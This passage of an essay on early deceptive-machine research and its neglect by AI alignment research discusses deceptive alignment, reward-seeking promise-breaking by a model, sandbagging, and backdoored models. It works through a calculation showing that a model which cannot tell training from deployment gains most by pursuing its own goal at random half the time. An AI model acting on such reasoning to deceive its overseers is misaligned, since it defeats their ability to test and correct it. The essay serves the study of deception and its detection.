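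Current systems again resemble the planning studies in outcome, since in both cases an observer goes wrong by expecting straightforward behaviour. But Dragan's robot arm moved as it did because a program had calculated what people would infer, whereas a model that leaves a hint out of its stated reasoning may simply have learned to omit some of what influenced it. Drift in that reasoning can also arise when confusing the reader brings no advantage. Stated reasoning is still useful evidence, since the late version of o3 sometimes wrote down its plan to break a promise.

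### A definition from animal signalling

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* considers definitions of deception based on false statements, on intention and on game theory, but adopts a functional one. It traces this approach to the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who in 1978 and 1984 analysed animal signals by how they influence the receiver. In the survey's version, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

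- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
- That action is reasonable given what the receiver believes after the signal.
- That belief differs from what the sender believes.

The survey aims to avoid mental states, but the last condition refers to one. Read literally, the condition would exclude a grasshopper's camouflage, because a grasshopper has no belief about whether it is a stone. The condition also allows deception that leaves the receiver with a true belief, as when the used-car seller lies about the brakes but is wrong about them. Skyrms's measure of misinformation avoids both problems because it compares the signal with the state of the world.

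The survey is more useful for telling deception from error. It proposes three signs that false information is part of a strategy: the false signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. The false claims made by agents in Paliskara and colleagues' teams do not yet meet this standard, because nobody has shown that the claims helped those agents. The feigned interest of Facebook's negotiating agents would also need further tests to meet it.

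Elsewhere, the survey applies the definition too broadly. It treats a scoring rule as a possible receiver, citing a program that circled to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. By that standard, Karl Sims's simulated creatures deceived their scoring program by falling over, even though the program recorded their speed correctly.

The survey also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it. But even in a population of robots that benefited from hiding food, about one in nine still lit up more than half the time they were at the food.

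### What the early researchers did not foresee

Most of the early machines had one task and one way to mislead, such as a blue light, a fallen marker or a route across a map. A language model uses the same ordinary language to give advice, write code and make promises, so it can deceive in many more ways, and its designers do not have to plan any of them. The survey's examples include agreeing with users to win their approval, claiming more knowledge than the model has, deliberately doing badly on a test, and hiding misinformation in polished technical prose.

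Some of the deceptive behavior in current AI systems probably comes from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, excuses and lies. The survey lists imitation of training data first among the sources of deceptive tendencies. Castelfranchi had expected software to mislead people while advising them, but as a choice that served its designers or users. Facebook's negotiation programs may have been an early, very limited example of software learning deception from human conversations.

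Roboticists also did not anticipate systems that reason about their own training, although Bostrom did. In the transcript about the broken promise, the late version of o3 wrote that its responses usually earned credit for passing tests, and chose to finish the task for that reason. The Lausanne robots had no information about the score that determined whether they reproduced.

What a system learns from text can also affect when it deceives. Wagner and Arkin had to enter the hiding robot's payoffs by hand. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs after training that included one set of invented documents, and in 9% after training that included another. Some of those documents described situations much like the test, but the model still had to apply what it had learned about the grader to a new case.

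## Why alignment research rarely cites this work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and they write a lot about systems that might deceive those developers. But they seem to make little use of the older research on deceptive machines. Checking reference lists is a rough way to test that impression.

### Three reference lists

The table shows which works in a small sample of three prominent ones on AI deception cite early work on deception by Castelfranchi, Floreano, Mitri, Wagner and Arkin, Dragan, Masters and Sardina, Sakama, or Rowe. Each pair counts as one name, which makes eight. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), set out the idea of deceptive alignment. The other two works are the 2023 preprint of the survey by Park and colleagues and the 2025 survey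 *AI Deception*.

| Reference list | Entries | Early work by the eight | Related work it does cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | 35 | None | None on deceptive machines |
| Park and colleagues (2023 preprint) | Just over 100 | None | Avida's digital organisms, Facebook's negotiating programs, a survey co-written by Masters |
| *AI Deception* (2025) | About 330 | Masters and Sardina's path-planning paper | Avida's digital organisms, a model of deception by Sarkadi and colleagues, several later papers on deceptive planning |

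Only one of the 24 possible matches between the three lists and the eight names occurred. This fits the claim that alignment research rarely cites the early work, but three lists are too few to show how rarely. One of the three contains a match, so even if they were a random sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite at least one of the eight could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The sample isn't random, because two of the lists come from surveys of deception, which should cite such work more often than an ordinary alignment paper would.

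The choice of names also affects the result. If it had included Lehman and colleagues, who published the story of the digital organisms, two out of three lists would have contained a match. Counting only direct citations also misses indirect use, because an author who cites a survey may be relying on dozens of older papers.

The 2025 survey cites about two dozen works from before 2015, but none of them describes a machine that deceives. They include Dawkins and Krebs on animal signals, the philosopher Paul Grice on conversation, a 1954 item on embezzlement and several papers on detecting fake product reviews.

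Policy writing has paid somewhat more attention to research on multi-agent systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, lists textbooks on such systems and a 1997 article by Sarit Kraus on negotiation between programs. But the report has 1,451 references, according to a summary by BISI (2026), a British research institute, so a few entries are weak evidence of how much it drew on the field.

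### People and workshops that connect the fields

Anca Dragan has worked in both fields. After the experiments on deceptive robot motion, Dragan turned to how machines learn what people want, and in 2024 took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The 2025 survey cites five papers that Dragan co-wrote, but not the work on deceptive motion. One of the five, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), is about when a robot would let a person switch it off. Two others, both from 2024, deal with systems that learn from human feedback and may deceive the people who give it.

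Jeffrey Rosenschein is a less obvious link. In 1989 he and Zlotkin worked out when a postman gains by hiding a letter. More than thirty years later, he joined Lion Schulz, Nitay Alon and Peter Dayan in studying negotiating agents that model each other's minds. The survey by Park and colleagues cites this later work as a case in which AI systems learned to deceive without explicit training to do so. The 2025 survey cites a related paper by the same four researchers, but neither survey cites the 1989 work.

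Two workshops called Deceptive AI, in August 2020 and August 2021, brought several of the older lines of research together. Their joint proceedings open with *Characterising deception in AI*, a survey by Peta Masters, Wally Smith, Liz Sonenberg and Michael Kirley. Park and colleagues cite this survey. The 2025 survey cites a different paper from the proceedings, about agents that learn to deceive in games where players have hidden roles.

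Ştefan Sarkadi studies deception in multi-agent systems and has used theory of mind to model it. *The evolution of deception*, which Sarkadi co-wrote, proposes that artificial agents could counter deceptive agents on social networks by acting as editors and investigative journalists. They would first have to understand deception, since "it takes one to know one". The paper concedes that such agents might also be able to deceive. An alignment researcher would probably treat that ability as the main problem, but the paper treats it as a side effect of something useful.

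Ward and colleagues brought older ideas into alignment research more directly, by testing their definition of deception in structural causal games against philosophers' requirements for such a definition. The 2025 survey cites their work, so alignment research has adopted definitions from philosophy more readily than experiments with robots.

### Separate conferences and separate words

One possible reason for the gap is that the two groups of researchers rarely meet. Bibliometric studies, which use publication records to map a field, offer some evidence. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals more with fairness, accountability and present harms. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conference series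 between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom.

By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. Five co-authorship steps connected only 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were shuffled at random. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities.

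The separation is real but less extreme than these figures suggest. With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors were still on 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields and counted as "mixed".

The study also doesn't measure the gap between alignment research and research on deceptive machines. The twelve conferences it covers include none of the main ones for robotics, planning or multi-agent systems, although one, AAAI, publishes some planning research. In the study, safety and ethics researchers publish at the same conferences and still collaborate less than chance would predict. By analogy, researchers who attend different conferences probably have even less contact.

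The division between safety and ethics may explain part of the neglect. The Sharkeys' objections to robots that seem to care and Danaher's account of robot betrayal are works of ethics, so an alignment researcher who reads little ethics would be unlikely to find them.

Vocabulary is another obstacle. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Its database search required a paper's title, abstract or keywords to include a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper on robots that leave false trails could easily contain none of these. The review also excluded papers that dealt with one narrow application and offered no wider lessons for AI safety. These criteria were reasonable for a review of safety research, but anyone who used them to find earlier work on deception would miss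 most of it.

Their results suggest another reason for the low counts. They sorted the risks that the papers addressed into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, and the rarest was "undesirable behavior". Deception was not a separate type. It was apparently a minor subject in peer-reviewed safety research when they ran their search in November 2023, and few authors therefore had reason to look up its history.

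### A field with other ancestors

Alignment research also has separate origins. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a highly intelligent machine might pose to humanity. Neither came from robotics or the study of negotiating programs. Engineers then turned concerns like theirs into a research programme, notably in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper listed five problems, none of which was deception: harmful side effects, exploiting flaws in a reward, supervising systems at scale, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions.

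Much of the early discussion took place outside journals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human extinction, describes much of the existing thinking on the subject as "still informally written" and non-technical. Eight of the 35 entries in Hubinger and colleagues' reference list are blog, forum or wiki posts, including three from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites used by alignment researchers. Their review of related work names no earlier research on deception. It covers seven topics, including robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it).

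This explanation fits 2019 better than 2025. The 2025 survey takes only four of its roughly 330 references from those two sites, and most of its references are ordinary research papers, yet it cites just one of the eight. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI safety doesn't come only from concern about extinction, and that much of it continues older engineering work on making systems reliable. That work doesn't lead back to deceptive robots either, because reliability engineers mostly deal with faults and accidents.

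Machine-learning researchers mainly cite recent work, and this simpler explanation may matter as much as any of these. More than nine in ten entries in the 2025 survey date from 2015 or later, and most of the work by the eight is older than that. Masters and Sardina's paper, the one match, is from 2017. Given this habit, alignment researchers would have left most of the early research uncited even if they had all liked it.

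### Deception on purpose

Many of the early researchers wanted to build agents that could deceive, whereas alignment researchers want to prevent deception. The 2025 survey covers deceptive planning and reinforcement learning in a short separate section, as "an alternative perspective" on how deception arises. The designer of such an agent makes the observer's beliefs part of what the agent tries to maximise, but in deceptive alignment nobody rewards deception as such.

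The difference in purpose explains some omissions, such as the robot that guarded its stores like a squirrel, but not the omission of Castelfranchi, who also asked how to prevent deception.

Alignment researchers may also see little point in studying scripted machines if the systems that worry them learn their behaviour. This fits many of the citations. Park and colleagues limit their survey to learned deception and discuss Facebook's negotiators and the digital organisms, neither of which followed a script. But it does not account for the absence of the Lausanne robots from all three lists. Their signals also arose without a script, through selection in controlled experiments with many repetitions. They would have suited a survey of systems that learned to deceive other agents at least as well as the digital organisms, for which the evidence is one researcher's recollection.

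Part of the reason is probably that Floreano, Mitri and Keller presented the Lausanne work largely as a biological study of how communication evolves. The 2025 survey does take its definition of deception from biologists' theory of signals, but it doesn't draw on the robot experiments that tested such theories.

Military funding seems to explain very little of this. The survey cites two papers on deceptive planning co-written by Brian Sadler of the US Army Research Laboratory but omits the Lausanne studies, which European public funders paid for. Some alignment researchers may still avoid military work on principle, but finding out would require asking them, because a reference list doesn't show why a paper was left out.

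### The case that the neglect is justified

Alignment researchers have a good argument that they didn't need to cite more of the early work, though none of these explanations settles the question.

The argument starts from the 2025 survey's distinction between programmed and emergent deception. A programmed deceiver has an objective that rewards deception. It chooses among strategies its designers have defined, so its behaviour is broadly predictable, and its designers can keep it in a closed setting. Emergent deception arises without such an objective, can take forms nobody listed in advance, and may appear when a system is already in use. A developer who knows how to make a robot mislead by knocking over a marker still can't tell whether a language model will hide what it can do.

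The eight works also did not study any system that knew people were training it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the central condition of deceptive alignment. The Lausanne robots had no information about the selection process. The planning programs reasoned about an observer, but the observer could not change their goals. An accurate description of all these machines would therefore not help researchers determine whether deceptive alignment occurs.

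Much of the early evidence also depends on its setting. The hiding robot's success rate depended on a trusting seeker, and the extra length of a deceptive path depended on the maps. Neither number helps predict what a large language model will do. Most people would have guessed the broader findings, such as that a deceiver benefits from knowing its target.

Finally, alignment researchers could already get the most useful ideas from other fields. Game theorists had explained bluffing, biologists had defined deception without requiring intention, and philosophers had analysed lying for centuries. A researcher with limited time could reasonably go directly to that work. Citations are supposed to support an argument, so an author doesn't have to cite every earlier project on deception.

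This case is convincing for the scripted machines, but weaker for the evolution experiments, which address how deceptive signals arise without a designer, and for planning research, which has exact results on how long behaviour can conceal a goal. It also concerns findings more than methods. The 2025 survey argues that researchers can learn from programmed deception because it lets them reproduce deceptive behaviour under controlled conditions and test ways of detecting it. Alignment researchers now do this routinely, so they too build deceptive machines, as the roboticists did. They train models with hidden objectives, or with "backdoors" that make them misbehave in response to a certain trigger, and then test whether other people or tools can find the problem.

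### Ideas worked out twice

If neglecting these earlier studies has hurt alignment research, we should see repeated work or avoidable mistakes. A few ideas do appear in both literatures, apparently developed independently.

The functional definition of deception is the clearest example. Wagner and Arkin borrowed it from biology, and the 2025 survey also took it from biology rather than from their work, so little was lost.

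A closer match concerns systems that can't tell whether they are being tested. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that developers could prevent deceptive alignment from causing harm by removing every detectable difference between training and normal use. A system that never encounters anything new in use has limited value, and some differences are very hard to remove. For example, a system might wait for the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody could solve during training. They added that even hiding the difference completely might not be enough, because a system could gamble that training was over.

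A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Suppose that a system acts once in training and once after release, and can't tell which is which. If it pursues its own goal in training, it gains nothing and the developers change it. If it behaves well in training and pursues its own goal after release, it gains 1. When it pursues its own goal with probability p each time, its expected gain is

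(1 − p) × p.

A system gains nothing if it always behaves well or if it never does. The best choice is p = 1/2, which gives an expected gain of 1/4. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, which has different payoffs, the best probability is about 0.61. They took the reasoning from a game theory puzzle about a driver who can't remember which motorway exits they have already passed.

Some of Avida's digital organisms had evolved a similar strategy years earlier. After Charles Ofria disguised the test with random numbers, they got past it by doing the rewarded calculations only part of the time. Lehman and colleagues published the story in 2018, a year before Hubinger and colleagues described their own analysis as speculative. Hubinger and colleagues could have cited it as a real case in which random behaviour defeated a disguised test. It would not have strengthened their main claim, because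 the organisms had no goals to protect and their strategy came from selection rather than from reasoning, as the theory requires.

Researchers in both fields also found that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that many objectives can fit the same behaviour in training, and they cite a 2016 proposal by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh to narrow down the possibilities by observing an agent in a range of environments. Planning researchers had introduced goal recognition design in 2014, which alters the environment for much the same purpose, and Masters and Sardina later worked out how long a route can conceal a goal.

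The planning results are more precise because they assume that the observer has a complete list of possible goals and knows how much effort every route takes. Nobody has such a list for a language model, but the results still offer a way to assess how informative a test is. If every plausible goal would lead to the same behaviour in a test, passing it repeatedly gives no evidence of which goal the system has.

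Security engineers' experience with decoys is also relevant to making test settings realistic, which the 2025 survey lists as an unsolved problem. According to the survey, artificial scenarios often put all the important clues together, and a model may act on them because they stand out, so the test can exaggerate how deceptive the model would be elsewhere. Cheswick had to keep an imaginary computer consistent for an intruder who was free to examine it, and Rowe studied which clues make a computer look like a decoy. The survey cites two general works on deception in computer security but not Rowe. Since these lessons come from human intruders, alignment researchers would have to test whether they hold for models.

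The neglect may have most harmed standards of evidence. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. *AI Deception* summarises their criticism that both fields relied on anecdotes, read human traits into ambiguous behaviour and lacked clear theories. Summerfield and colleagues drew on primate research, but people studying communication in artificial agents had met the same problem, and Noble and Cliff had warned in 1996 against explaining simulated agents by their supposed intentions.

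The Lausanne researchers also gave an example of a good control by comparing robots whose lights were visible to others with robots whose lights were not. To test whether a language model misleads its overseer, researchers could similarly train one copy whose statements affect its reward and another whose statements do not, then count the false statements each makes.
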